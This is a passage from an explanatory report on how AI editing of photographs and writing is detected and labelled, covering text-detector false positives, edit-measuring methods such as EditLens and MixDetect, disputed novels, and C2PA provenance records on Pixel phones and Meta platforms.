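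Enhancing a picture after it has been edited makes the edited area harder to find. *TGIF2* (2026), a benchmark of inpainted images, tests this by running edited pictures through Real-ESRGAN, a popular AI upscaler. Methods for finding the edited area did much worse on the upscaled versions. The upscaler rebuilds the whole frame, so the inpainted area and the rest of the photograph probably end up with similar traces. A phone or photo app that automatically enhances pictures could have the same effect.

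A camera does not have to search for the generated parts, because its software has both the picture that goes into an AI step and the one that comes out. An earlier proposal described by Masud and colleagues uses this to save a mask with the photograph. If *x* is the picture before the AI step and *y* the picture after it, the mask marks each pixel *p* where

|y(p) − x(p)| > τ

The threshold τ sets how large a change must be for the mask to mark it. With a low threshold, the mask marks harmless sharpening across the whole picture, and with a high one it may miss a thin stroke that turns an "i" into an "l". The mask shows where the picture changed but not what it looked like before.

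The method by Masud and colleagues stores enough information to recover the earlier picture. While the phone still has both versions, it adjusts a small network to predict the difference between them, then saves the 180-kilobyte network in the photograph's file. Anyone who opens the file can run the network on the finished photograph and subtract the predicted difference. The software took about three seconds per photograph on a powerful graphics processor, but the researchers did not run it on a phone.

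They measured accuracy by PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio), which converts into a typical error per pixel on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. The comparison method was a much larger network that had only the finished photograph to work from:

| Test | Typical error with stored data | Typical error without stored data |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged photographs | 6 | 6 |
| Enlarged text | 7 | 11 |
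| Brightened night scenes | 4 | 18 |

The stored data helped most with night scenes, because a brightened picture does not show how dark the original was. For ordinary enlarged photographs, the larger network did almost as well without stored data. In a separate test on 12-megapixel images, a version of the method that used a mask to focus on the changed pixels needed 401 kilobytes. Its typical error was about 8, compared with 4 to 5 for the standard version.

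These results depend on what the researchers accepted as the earlier, authentic picture. For enlarged photographs, it was the output of another neural network, trained with a reconstruction objective instead of a generative one. For text, it was a small picture enlarged by a conventional formula. Both choices are reasonable. A camera maker would have to make a similar choice, because the phone has already merged, cleaned and recoloured a photograph before the zoom model receives it.

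## When does edited writing stop being human writing?

A phone that alters a photograph with a generative model could save the earlier picture in the same file. An essay or a novel usually reaches its readers without its drafts, so anyone who doubts it can examine only the finished words. Developers built most AI-detection software to distinguish text that a person wrote unaided from text that a chatbot wrote from a prompt, but much current writing is neither. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI study of more than a million ChatGPT conversations, in which about two-thirds of the writing requests asked the chatbot to change text that the user had supplied.

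### What text detectors measure

Many early detectors relied on perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to a language model, the kind of model behind chatbots. Given the beginning of a sentence, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. If *p_i* is the probability it gave to the *i*-th word that the writer actually used, a text of *n* words has

perplexity = (p_1 · p_2 · … · p_n)^(−1/n)

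Four words with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 have a perplexity of about 2.8. Four less probable words, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.1, have a perplexity of about 18. Chatbots tend to pick probable words, so detectors that measure perplexity treat a low value as a sign of AI writing. But people who write in simple or conventional phrases also produce text with low perplexity.

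Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, sort detectors into three families. The first uses raw statistics such as perplexity. The second makes more careful comparisons, for instance between the probabilities that two language models assign to the same text. The third consists of classifiers, such as the commercial detectors Pangram and GPTZero, trained on large collections of human and AI writing.

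AI editing and AI generation leave different traces. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, measured 14 features of style in about 45,000 human and generated texts and in 273,420 AI-edited human texts. Generated texts had a much more varied vocabulary than human ones and used the words in it more evenly. In edited texts, vocabulary was only slightly more varied than in human texts and word use was less even. The clearest change was in lexical density, the share of words that carry content rather than grammar. The 14 features distinguished edited text well from generated text, but much less well from ordinary human text.

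Text detectors have no equivalent of a sensor fingerprint. A photograph contains millions of pixels from one device, while a 500-word essay contains only 500 words from a vocabulary everybody shares, and the writer can replace any of them. A language model's output has typical patterns too, but millions of people use the same model, and some people write like it without using it.

This also makes a detector's verdict hard to check. Plagiarism software can show the passage a student copied, but, as *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out, a detector returns only a label and a score. Even the score's meaning can be unclear. *Who Wrote This?* gives the example of a teacher who sees "98% AI-generated" and cannot tell whether this is the probability that AI wrote the essay, the probability that the student used AI at some point, or the share of the text that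 looks like AI.

### Polishing a human text by degrees

*Almost AI, Almost Human* (Saha and Feizi, 2025) started with 300 human texts, including blog posts, emails and speeches, written before chatbots were widely used. The researchers asked five language models to polish each text to four degrees, from "extremely minor" to "major", or to change a set share of its words, from 1 to 75 percent. In one blog post, GPT-4o's extremely minor edit added commas, capitalised "wednesday" and marked film titles for italics. The researchers discarded versions whose meaning had drifted and ran twelve detectors on the remaining 14,713.

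Even this much editing raised the flag rates sharply. The table gives the results for three commercial detectors when Llama 2, an older model from Meta, did the polishing:

| Detector | Untouched human texts flagged | Flagged after extremely minor polishing |
|---|---|---|
| ZeroGPT | 3.7% | 32.3% |
| Pangram | 0% | 42.6% |
| GPTZero | 7.5% | 64.7% |

Some detectors flagged lightly and heavily AI-edited texts at similar rates. RoBERTa-large flagged 47.7 percent of texts with minor polishing and 52.0 percent of those with major polishing. Fast-DetectGPT flagged about 10 percent of texts whether the editing model was told to change 1 percent of the words or 75 percent.

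The figures for the commercial detectors probably overstate how often their users would have seen a text flagged. Saha and Feizi set each detector's threshold at the score that best separated 300 human texts from 300 generated ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, this was 0.01 for Pangram and 0.03 for GPTZero, so a very faint sign of AI was enough for a flag. The models also didn't follow the editing instructions exactly. Only 196 of Llama 2's 300 extremely minor versions passed the check on meaning, compared with at least 293 for each of the other models, which suggests that Llama 2 often changed too much. GPT-4o changed too little. When told to change 75 percent of the words, it produced texts with an average edit distance of 0.38 from the originals, where 0 means identical.

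Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, used a threshold of 0.5 on 642 abstracts of academic papers. They had Google's Gemini 3 Flash produce three new versions of each abstract. The 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015 give the clearest results, because no chatbot could have helped write the originals:

| Version of the abstract | Flagged by Pangram 3.2 | Flagged by GPTZero |
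|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% |
| Polished, with only the abstract to work from | 64.4% | 37.6% |
| Polished, with the full article for context | 80.1% | 45.4% |
| Written afresh from the article | 97.4% | 84.3% |

Karr and colleagues describe the first kind of polishing as a stand-in for help that many guidelines permit. However, their prompt asked for better, more human-sounding prose with at least some changes, and did not limit the model to correcting grammar. The 64.4 percent is therefore a flag rate for rewritten sentences, and those flags are errors only if AI is allowed to rewrite sentences.

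They then ran all the texts through a "humanizer", a program that disguises AI writing. Fewer than 4 percent of the disguised AI versions still scored above the threshold on Pangram or GPTZero. A student who openly used AI to improve a paragraph was far more likely to trigger a flag than one who had AI write the paragraph and then disguised it. The gap may have narrowed since, because vendors respond to such findings. Pangram says that version 3.3, released in May 2026, is better at detecting humanized text.

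The choice of editing model also affects how accurately a detector classifies edited text. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) tested GPT-4o as a detector. It correctly classified 99.2 percent of untouched articles. At a 25 percent polishing setting, it correctly classified 97.3 percent of articles polished by Mistral but only 87.0 percent of those polished by Llama 3. Two people who make equally light use of AI can therefore face different risks of an accusation, depending on the tool they choose.

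### Measuring the amount of editing

Classifying edited text as either human or AI works poorly, so Thai and colleagues built EditLens to estimate how much AI changed a text. They distinguish text in which a person and AI wrote separate passages, so each sentence has one author, from text in which AI paraphrased a person's writing, so the ideas are human but the wording is mostly AI's. Labeling each word as human or AI doesn't work for the second kind.

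They define the degree of editing by comparing the original text *x* with the edited text *y*. One measure uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, in which similar texts point in similar directions:

Δ(x, y) = 1 − cos(e_x, e_y)

Here e_x and e_y are the two embeddings, and identical texts score 0. The other measure is based on the share of phrases in the edited text that have a close counterpart in the original. If 150 of 200 phrases do, the similarity is 0.75 and the degree of editing is 0.25. Deleting sentences does not raise this degree of editing, because the remaining phrases still have counterparts.

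To check these measures, the researchers asked three people who regularly read AI writing which of two edited versions contained more AI editing. Their answers agreed with each measure at about 0.67, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is reasonable but far from exact.

In practice, a teacher or publisher has only the edited text. Thai and colleagues therefore collected 303 editing instructions, had AI models apply them to human texts, calculated the degree of editing for each pair and trained a language model to predict it from the edited version alone. As with a network that sharpens a blurred photograph, the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is an average, here over all the originals that could have led to the same finished text:

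E[Δ(X, y) | Y = y]

Suppose a paragraph is equally likely to have come from a good draft that AI barely touched (a degree of AI editing of 0.1) or a rough one that it largely rewrote (0.7). The best prediction from the paragraph alone is 0.4, which is wrong in both cases. More training data cannot fix this, because the missing information is in the draft.

EditLens sorted texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated with 90.2 percent accuracy, compared with 74.7 percent for GPTZero and 73.0 percent for an older Pangram model. The researchers built the test set themselves, and three of the four work at Pangram, so the comparison favours their system. EditLens's scores generally rise with the amount of editing. Of nine instructions offered by the writing assistant Grammarly, "Fix any mistakes" produced the lowest scores, and requests to summarise a text or make it more detailed produced the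 highest.

Pangram now uses this technology in its product, which labels text according to its score. In version 3.3, a score up to 0.25 means human, 0.25 to 0.5 lightly assisted, 0.5 to 0.75 moderately assisted, and 0.75 or more AI. Pangram illustrated an earlier version with one human paragraph that ChatGPT edited in three ways. Cleaning it up for a literary journal gave a score of 0.52 and the label "lightly edited". Making the language more vibrant gave 0.79, or "moderately edited", and rewriting it in the style of the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro gave 0.89, or "fully AI". Version 3.3 rescaled the scores, so readers need to know which version produced a score to interpret it.

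Pangram admits that the boundaries are "more of an art than a science", according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The site also reports that free users see only two labels. Lightly assisted text appears as "Human" and moderately assisted text as "AI-generated", so the same essay can get a different label depending on whether the reader pays.

Detectors also differ in how they define the categories between "human" and "AI". GPTZero's "AI written" label includes human text that AI has rewritten, according to *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, and its "mixed" label covers documents with both human-written and AI-generated parts. Epoch AI, a research group, tested three detectors and counted a "mixed" verdict on an AI-written passage as a miss.

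A single score can also hide different kinds of editing. Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *MixDetect*, separate the scope of editing *Q*, the share of words that AI affected, from its intensity *M*, the average size of the change to those words. The overall amount of editing is

S = Q · M

If AI makes small changes of size 0.2 to half the words in an essay, *S* is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. If it inserts new words that make up a tenth of the essay, and each counts as a change of size 1, the maximum, *S* is also 0.1. A teacher might accept the first essay but object to the second.

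To train the system, Bao and colleagues line up each original with its edited version. An unchanged word gets no score, an inserted word gets 1, and a replaced word gets a score that depends on how much its meaning in context differs from the original's. Deleted words can't be labeled because they don't appear in the edited version. Given only the finished text, the system ranks an edited word above an unedited one about 88.5 percent of the time. Its estimates of how much a replaced word changed are much weaker, with a correlation of only 0.38.

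The system distinguishes AI editing from human editing. In 86 sets of student essays, a person's own revision left the average score almost unchanged, at about 0.011. AI revisions of the same essays averaged 0.594, and every one scored higher than both human versions. When professional writers edited AI-generated texts, the score fell in 97 percent of cases with one version of the system and 78 percent with the other. A low score may therefore mean that a person wrote the text or thoroughly revised what AI wrote. Bao and colleagues warn against using the system as the sole basis for a misconduct decision.

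*Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of the information in an output comes from what the person typed in. Information is measured by how unpredictable the text is to a model. If a paragraph measures 1,000 bits without context but only 400 bits when the model has the writer's notes, the notes account for 600 of the 1,000 bits, or 60 percent. The calculation requires the notes, so a writer who kept them can use it, but a skeptical reader without them can't.

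The amount of editing doesn't show who had the ideas, and neither does a detector's label. *Beyond the Final Actor* (2026) proposes labelling a text's creator and editor separately. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) separates ideas from prose, which gives four combinations of human or AI ideas in human or AI prose. The detector Pangram 4.1 wrongly flagged none of the fully human documents and caught 96.7 percent of the fully AI ones. The researchers did not score it on human ideas in AI prose, the combination that causes most arguments about editing.

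### Writers of English as a second language

The best-known evidence against text detectors comes from essays written without AI. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that Chinese students had written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3 percent of them as AI-generated. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) gives a corresponding average of 5.1 percent for 88 essays by American eighth-graders. When Liang's team had ChatGPT improve the word choice in the TOEFL essays, they looked more human to the detectors, and the rate fell to 11.6 percent.

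Perplexity explains much of this. Liang's doctoral thesis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), reports that the 18 essays flagged by all seven detectors had significantly lower perplexity than the others. Learners use a smaller vocabulary and safer phrases, which a language model can easily predict.

The result is still widely cited, but it describes the detectors of 2023. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel found no evidence that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants, or applicants who took TOEFL or a similar test, more often than others. *Different Time, Different Language* found no systematic bias against non-native speakers in Czech essays. Pangram 4 flagged only 2 of 20,100 web pages from before chatbots, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. But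 some problems persist. The detection company Turnitin found a significant difference between native and non-native writers in texts shorter than 300 words. Pangram's notes on version 3.3 list fewer false positives on non-native English as an improvement, which implies that the previous version made such errors.

Free detectors from research groups are less reliable. Park and colleagues obtained 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native writers from an editing company, along with versions corrected by its human editors. On manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, 13 public detectors at their standard settings had false positive rates ranging from 0 to 100 percent. Human editing alone raised the false positive rate of Fast-DetectGPT from 25.2 to 31.6 percent and lowered that of another detector, MAGE, from 16.7 to 7.6 percent. Each manuscript had the same writers and content before and after editing,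 so the detectors were partly measuring polish. The study did not include Pangram or GPTZero, and one of the researchers works for the editing company.

### When people pick up a chatbot's words

Human writing can also become more like AI writing without the use of any tool, because people adopt words they keep reading. Suppose a word appears in 20 of every 1,000 AI-written pages and 1 of every 1,000 human-written ones. Finding it on a page gives a likelihood ratio of 20 in favour of AI. If people start using the word in 5 of every 1,000 pages, the ratio falls to 4, even though the chatbots' writing hasn't changed.

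Hiromu Yakura and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development found that speakers in academic talks on YouTube used words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", more often after its release. Speech is useful to study because no software corrects it as the speaker talks, though some speakers may have read from scripts that a chatbot helped write.

Drift in writing is harder to establish. Karr and colleagues also ran the detectors on untouched abstracts published between 2023 and 2025. Pangram flagged 14.9 percent and GPTZero 8.9 percent, whereas neither had flagged any from 2013 to 2015. Some of the recent writers may have used AI without saying so, and others may write more like a chatbot than their predecessors did, but the data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. The rates also varied by subject, with Pangram flagging 2.1 percent of the recent chemistry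 abstracts and 26.6 percent of those in theology.

Detector scores were also higher in texts with more long words and more words from a standard academic vocabulary list. The texts included AI-polished versions, so these correlations of 0.30 to 0.35 do not show that academic vocabulary causes false positives in purely human text.

Hidden AI use also makes the reference class hard to update. A tester who collects recent texts must find out how each author worked, for example by watching them write or examining their drafts.

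### What counts as acceptable help

Detection research has no shared definition of AI text. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) finds that datasets and methods often use their own criteria, sometimes without stating them. Organisations that have to make decisions about writing have set their own standards, which differ considerably.

The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, grants its Human Authored certification mark only to texts written entirely by people, except for a "de minimis" (very small) amount that generative AI produced or changed. Writers may use spelling and grammar tools that suggest changes to individual words, and Publishers Weekly (2025) also lists brainstorming and research as acceptable uses. Under the Guild's editing guidance, a manuscript is ineligible if its author used AI to rewrite full sentences.

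This line resembles MixDetect's distinction between scope and intensity. A novel with small AI corrections on every page (wide scope, low intensity) could still qualify, but a novel with one chapter written by AI (narrow scope, high intensity) could not. The Guild doesn't test the books, however, and relies on authors to sign a statement certifying their own work. Since March 2026, any author with a book published in the United States can apply, according to the Authors Guild's *Human Authored Certification*. Non-members pay $10 per title and verify their identity.

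Amazon's self-publishing service allows AI-generated text but requires authors to disclose it. When it introduced this rule in 2023, authors had to report text that AI had generated, even if they had edited it heavily, but not their own text that AI had edited. A novelist who had AI rewrite every sentence of their own draft could therefore fail the Guild's test and still have nothing to report to Amazon.

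Universities often let teachers decide whether students may use AI editing tools. The University of Notre Dame's *Policy Update* (2024) tells instructors that when a detector flags text from such a tool, this "is not a false positive", because the tool did generate some of the wording. The flag may not matter if the instructor allowed the tool. The guidance adds that using a tool's suggestions without attribution can count as academic dishonesty. Karr and colleagues, at the same university, instead treat a flag as weak evidence and would combine it with drafts, revision histories and the student's explanation.

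The American master's programme in the admissions study has a stricter rule. Applicants must complete their essays themselves, and since 2023 they have had to sign a statement that they did not use generative AI. In the 2025 cycle, GPTZero still flagged at least one essay as primarily AI-written for 56 percent of applicants.

The programme did not run a detector in the years studied, but its rule may still have had an effect. In 2023 and 2024, each flagged essay was associated with a 1.5-point lower chance of admission among otherwise similar applicants. Admissions officers also gave lower ratings to essays they suspected were AI-written, and they identified AI-written essays better than chance but much less reliably than commercial detectors. An applicant could therefore lose marks because an officer suspected AI use, without being accused and given a chance to respond.

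Academic publishing can be more permissive. Bao and colleagues say in their paper on detecting AI editing that they used generative AI to make the paper easier to read.

### Three disputed novels

In March 2026, the publisher Hachette cancelled the American edition of Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl* and stopped selling it in Britain, after readers on social media alleged that the book was mostly AI-written. 凤凰网's *AI写作指控席卷出版业* (2026), a Chinese summary of *WIRED*'s reporting, says Pangram classified about 78 percent of the text as AI-generated. Ballard denied writing with AI and said an editor had used it to revise an earlier, self-published version.

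A detector cannot easily settle this, because it can give a human draft heavily edited with AI the same label as AI-generated text. This happens to a human paragraph in Pangram's own Ishiguro example. If Ballard's account is right and the editor's software rewrote whole sentences, the book would fail the Authors Guild's test even though a person had written the story.

The Haitian-Canadian author Thélyson Orélien lost his publisher without anyone establishing how he wrote his prize-winning novel, *C'était ça ou mourir*. In September 2026, Stargardter and Cheng reported in *Canadian and French publishers stand by author accused of using AI* that he denied using AI to write it and that his publishers defended him. The following month, the novel dropped out of contention for the Prix Goncourt, France's best-known literary prize, over the AI allegations and separate claims of plagiarism. Orélien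 then stopped gathering evidence that he had written it himself, according to *Quebec author drops effort to prove novel was not written* (Entangled Text, 2026), which appeared on the news page of a company that sells AI writing software.

Later in October, his Canadian publisher, Boréal, cut ties with him after an outside analysis found AI-related markers in the metadata of some of his files. But Entangled Text's *Canadian publisher Boréal cuts ties with author* (2026) reports that Boréal could not establish how he had used AI and thought there might never be a definitive answer. In November, the German publisher Rowohlt also cancelled its edition, citing undisclosed use of generative AI, according to Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026).

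In a third case, also in November, the literary agent Sara O'Keefe withdrew Kathryn O'Connor Mertens's first novel, *Wild Horse Country*, after a British publisher's Pangram scan suggested that AI might have written it. She did so even though Mertens had given her eleven drafts and a notebook of plans, as O'Keefe acknowledged in a letter to colleagues that Kathleen Schmidt reprinted on Substack. The agency's contract prohibits AI use, and Mertens had said when she signed that she had not used any. Schmidt also mentions that two other detectors did not flag the book.

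According to Entangled Text's *Agent pulls debut Wild Horse Country after a Pangram flag* (2026), the deals being cancelled reportedly include a two-book contract in Germany. The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book* reports that Mertens offers her drafts, handwritten notes and research as proof that she wrote the book. At the end of November she was taking legal advice, and no one had established whether the Pangram flag was correct.

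Several companies now sell software that records an author's typing and revisions for use in such disputes. Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, told *WIRED* that a writer could still retype AI text while the software was recording, or use a program that imitates typing.

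## What do provenance records say about a partly generated photograph?

By default, the camera app on Google's Pixel 10 phones attaches a signed C2PA record to every JPEG it captures, whereas writers who want proof of authorship have to switch on recording software before they start. The C2PA record contains only what Google's software writes into it, so someone at Google has to decide how it describes a photograph that a model partly generated.

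### What a record contains

The specification by C2PA, the industry coalition behind the standard, defines a record as a set of statements that software ties to a file and signs. For a new photograph, the camera software does this in four steps:

1. It writes the statements. One lists the actions that produced the file, starting with its creation. Others can give details of the camera or contain a thumbnail.
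2. It calculates a hash, a short string of characters computed from the contents of the file, and adds it to the statements. Changing a single pixel gives a completely different hash.
3. It lists the statements in a "claim" and signs the claim with a private key, a secret number that should never leave the device.
4. It attaches a certificate that links the key to a signer, such as the phone's manufacturer.

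An app that opens the photograph recalculates the hash and compares it with the stored one. It then checks the signature and whether the certificate leads back to an authority on a trusted list. The coalition maintains its own such list (C2PA, 2025).

These checks make it hard to move a record from one picture to another. Android Authority's *It's surprisingly easy to remove Google's digital AI watermark* (2025) describes an attempt to swap the records of an original photograph and an AI-edited version. Google Photos reported that the information was missing, modified or unrecognised, and C2PA's public website reported tampering.

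An editing program that supports the standard keeps the old record and adds a new one, which starts with the action "opened" and refers to the earlier file. If a newspaper crops a photojournalist's picture in such a program, a reader can see both the capture and the crop.

C2PA defines authenticity as a set of facts that software can verify have not been tampered with. By that definition, a picture of an airliner with generated wings is authentic if its record is intact. A valid signature does not show that the scene is real, and, as *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* points out, it cannot reveal steps that nobody recorded.

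### The terms between "captured" and "generated"

C2PA requires software to state the source of any newly created picture. The terms come mostly from IPTC's *Digital Source Type*, a list maintained by a standards body for the news industry. Of the 17 terms in use, eight matter most for phone photographs:

| Term | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Digital capture | Media that a camera captured from real life |
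| Multi-frame computational capture | Several captured frames that software merged automatically, possibly with "non-generative AI" |
| Algorithmically altered | Changes by an algorithm that leave the main content alone, such as sharpening or noise reduction |
| Human-edited | Changes that a person made with non-generative tools |
| Composite of captured elements | A mix of elements that all come from real life |
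| Edited using generative AI | Corrections or additions by a generative model, such as a filled-in area |
| Composite including generative AI elements | A mix in which at least one element is generated |
| Created using generative AI | Media made by a model trained on captured content |

IPTC has added terms to the middle of its list of digital source types as tools have changed. In 2023 it added a term for generative edits, which covers pictures that AI has filled in or extended, because "synthetic composite" was not specific enough, according to IPTC's *New digital source type term added*. In September 2024 it added a term for multi-frame capture, which includes the HDR processing common in phones.

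The list does not explain how to tell generative from non-generative AI, and only the manufacturer could say which kind a night mode uses to reduce noise. Some cases also don't clearly fit any of the terms. "Algorithmically altered" covers noise reduction only if a person started or configured it, but a phone removes noise automatically. "Multi-frame computational capture" includes automatic processing, but only of merged frames, so a single frame cleaned up by a neural network would probably count as an ordinary digital capture.

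C2PA's list of actions has a similar problem. Its technical specification, *Content Credentials*, describes noise reduction and sharpening as "non-editorial", and defines an editorial change as one that alters the intent or meaning of the content. Software has to choose the description in advance for each type of processing, but the effect on meaning varies from picture to picture. A manufacturer could reasonably list an upscaler as an enhancement, but that description would be wrong for a photograph in which the upscaler turned "mail" into "mall".

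C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026) recommends that an editing tool record which area of a file AI changed. In one sample, the record marks a rectangle of 415 by 390 pixels where AI removed a tree. In another, it marks three paragraphs that a writing assistant produced in a PDF, so the method also works for text in some formats. Marking an area suits object removal but not generative zoom, which rebuilds the whole frame. Tools that cannot identify the area may leave it out. An optional field gives the degree of human oversight, for example "prompt guided".

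Even C2PA's samples are inconsistent. The one with the tree uses the term meant for generative edits, but another, in which AI enhances an existing file, uses the term meant for media that a model created entirely. That second term applies to one step in the file's history, but an app that only searches the record for it would treat an enhanced photograph as a fully generated picture. An app could make the opposite mistake when a person retouches a generated image, because the latest step is a human edit and the generated origin appears only in the earlier record. C2PA also describes the document as guidance that developers are free not to follow.

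### How the Pixel 10 labels its photographs

Android Authority's reviewer checked what Google Photos displays for pictures from a Pixel 10 Pro:

| Picture | Label |
|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph | "Media captured with a camera" |
| Panorama | The same, with a note that multiple images were combined |
| Portrait, long exposure, or Add Me, which merges shots so that the photographer can appear in a group | Captured with a camera, plus "Edited with non-AI tools" |
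| Crop, brightness change or filter in Google Photos | Captured with a camera, plus "Edited with non-AI tools" |
| Object erased, moved or resized with Magic Editor | "Edited with AI tools" |
| Zoom from 30x to 100x | "Edited with AI tools" |

According to Google's help page, the AI label in Google Photos covers edits in which generative AI creates new pixels. Some other companies' apps record edits without specifying whether they involved AI, and Google Photos labels those photos "May have been edited by AI tools".

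Google's rule depends on what a model does, not on whether the phone uses one. Portrait mode counts as a non-AI edit, although phones typically use trained models to separate the subject from the background. The label on an ordinary photograph covers all processing between the sensor and the saved file, including any neural noise reduction or colour correction, but does not list the steps. Auto Best Take, which can blend frames from several moments into one group photograph, would presumably count as a combination of images if every face came from a real frame.

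A record can omit these steps and still comply with the C2PA standard. Software can mark its list of actions as complete in an optional field. If that field is missing or set to false, readers may assume that unlisted steps took place.

IPTC writes the vocabulary and C2PA requires a term, but the software maker chooses which term to use. Certification does little to check that choice. Lynch and Hanna explain that the Pixel camera app holds the highest security rating in C2PA's certification programme. Before issuing the app a certificate, Google's servers verify that the phone is genuine, that its system started securely, that the app is the registered one and that a security chip protects the key. These checks give good reason to believe that Google's camera app wrote the label, but they don't establish whether "captured with a camera" fairly describes the phone's processing. Another manufacturer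 could label photos from a similar camera differently.

If researchers used Pixel labels to sort photographs for testing a detector, portraits would be classed as real and 100x zooms as AI-edited. The sorting would be consistent, but it would follow Google's definition of "real".

### Meta's labels on real photographs

Platforms that display these records have to reduce them to a few words. In May 2024, Meta began labeling posts "Made with AI" based on users' disclosures and signals in uploaded files, including C2PA and IPTC data. Photographers soon found the label on real pictures that they had only retouched. Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, found it on a photograph of a basketball game and suspected that a change in Adobe's cropping tool had triggered it.

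IPTC already had separate terms for pictures edited with generative AI and pictures created by it, but Meta gave both the same label. In July 2024, Meta changed the label's wording to "AI info" and acknowledged that minor retouching had triggered the old label. In September, it moved the label for AI-edited pictures into the post's menu but kept it visible on pictures it detected as fully generated.

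This ended the accusation that photographers had objected to, but people scrolling through Instagram must now open the menu to see the difference between an untouched photograph and one from which AI has removed a person. Some AI edits are also neither detected nor disclosed. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) reports that most platforms leave the labelling of AI-made content mainly to their users.

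### Why Google wants to label real photographs too

Lynch and Hanna argue that platforms should separate media with verifiable proof of how it was made from media without such proof, instead of dividing pictures into "AI" and "not AI". This is why even an ordinary Pixel photograph carries a record. Their main reason is the implied truth effect, in which labels on some items make people trust the unlabelled ones more.

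Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, demonstrated this with news headlines. In their second experiment, 1,568 Americans each saw 16 true and 16 false headlines and said which they would consider sharing. One group saw no labels. For another, 12 of the false headlines carried a "FALSE" stamp:

| Headline | Would share, no labels in use | Would share, some false headlines stamped |
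|---|---|---|
| False, with a stamp | – | 16.1% |
| False, without a stamp | 29.8% | 36.2% |
| True, without a stamp | 40.9% | 44.5% |

The stamps greatly reduced sharing of the headlines that carried them, but made the four false headlines without stamps more popular. In an earlier experiment with 5,271 people, a less noticeable warning had a smaller effect on how accurate people thought the headlines were. Of the participants asked about unlabelled headlines, 21.5 percent believed that fact-checkers had verified them.

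People do not have to reason badly to produce this result. Suppose that a headline is true with probability *p*, and that fact-checkers stamp a share *q* of the false ones and make no mistakes. The probability that an unstamped headline is true is then

P(true | no stamp) = p / [p + (1 − p)(1 − q)]

In the experiment, *p* was 0.5 and *q* was 0.75, which gives 0.5 / 0.625 = 80 percent, matching the 16 of 20 unstamped headlines that were true. Trusting unstamped headlines more was sensible on average, but it also meant trusting the four false ones more.

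Pennycook and colleagues also tested a remedy by showing a third group "FALSE" on 12 false headlines and "TRUE" on 12 true ones. If fact-checkers cover true and false headlines equally, a missing stamp is not evidence either way, and the probability returns to *p*. In this group, the implied truth effect disappeared and reversed slightly.

For AI labels, *q* is the share of AI-made pictures that a platform labels. If a tenth of pictures are AI-made and the platform labels a fifth of those, a missing label raises the probability that a picture is free of AI from 90 to about 92 percent. Viewers who overestimate *q* will be more reassured by a missing label than they should be.

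The headline experiments were about truth, whereas an AI label describes how a picture was made. Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested AI labels by asking 1,354 people to judge true and false claims illustrated with human-made or AI-generated images. The labels made people less likely to believe claims with AI-generated images, whether the claims were true or false, and more likely to believe false claims with human-made images. Many apparently used the label as a guide to whether the claim was true. Google's *Determining trustworthiness through provenance and context* warns against this, because an old photograph with a false caption can mislead people without any AI.

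*Unspectacular Feed* describes a study by Li and Lu in which readers responded better to generated news images when the label gave protecting someone's privacy, rather than lower costs, as the reason for using AI. The generated images still reduced trust in the news organisation compared with photographs.

Google's proposal resembles the remedy of Pennycook and colleagues, but "Media captured with a camera" does not mean "TRUE". The proposal also shifts suspicion onto pictures without complete records. Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, studied how social media users respond to such records. According to a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, people trusted media less when the record was incomplete, as can happen when an editing program does not support the standard. As a result, some people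 became less accurate at judging whether media was true.

This problem would grow as more cameras adopt the standard. Suppose generated pictures never carry a camera's record. If 10 percent of real photographs reach the viewer with one, the lack of a record has a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.9, or about 1.1, in favour of a generated picture. If 95 percent do, the ratio is 1 / 0.05 = 20. The owner of an old phone would then face much more suspicion for the same photographs.

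Google does not yet apply its own principle consistently. Google Photos adds to an existing record after any edit, but it creates a new record only after an AI edit. An older photograph, such as one from a Pixel 9, therefore still has no record after a crop but gains one after an AI edit.

### Where people see the records, and where records get lost

Google Photos summarizes a picture's provenance record under "How this was made" in the picture's details, including the name of the company that signed the record. Engadget's *Google Pixel 10 phones will narc on AI-edited images* reports that Google Images, Lens and Circle to Search can also read these records. *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos* (Sood, 2026) reports that the Android version of Google Messages now can too. Users can press and hold a picture, video or audio message and open its details to see whether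 a camera captured it and whether anyone edited it with AI. The web version of Messages does not show this.

Sood cautions that a file without a record may still be AI-made, and records often disappear before a picture reaches the viewer. C2PA acknowledges in its advice to developers that social media platforms commonly remove or damage records when resizing pictures. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that screenshots, format conversion and most other uploads do the same. People can also remove records deliberately. Android Authority's reviewer deleted the record from a 100x zoom photograph but kept its date and camera details, and Google Photos no longer showed any sign of AI.

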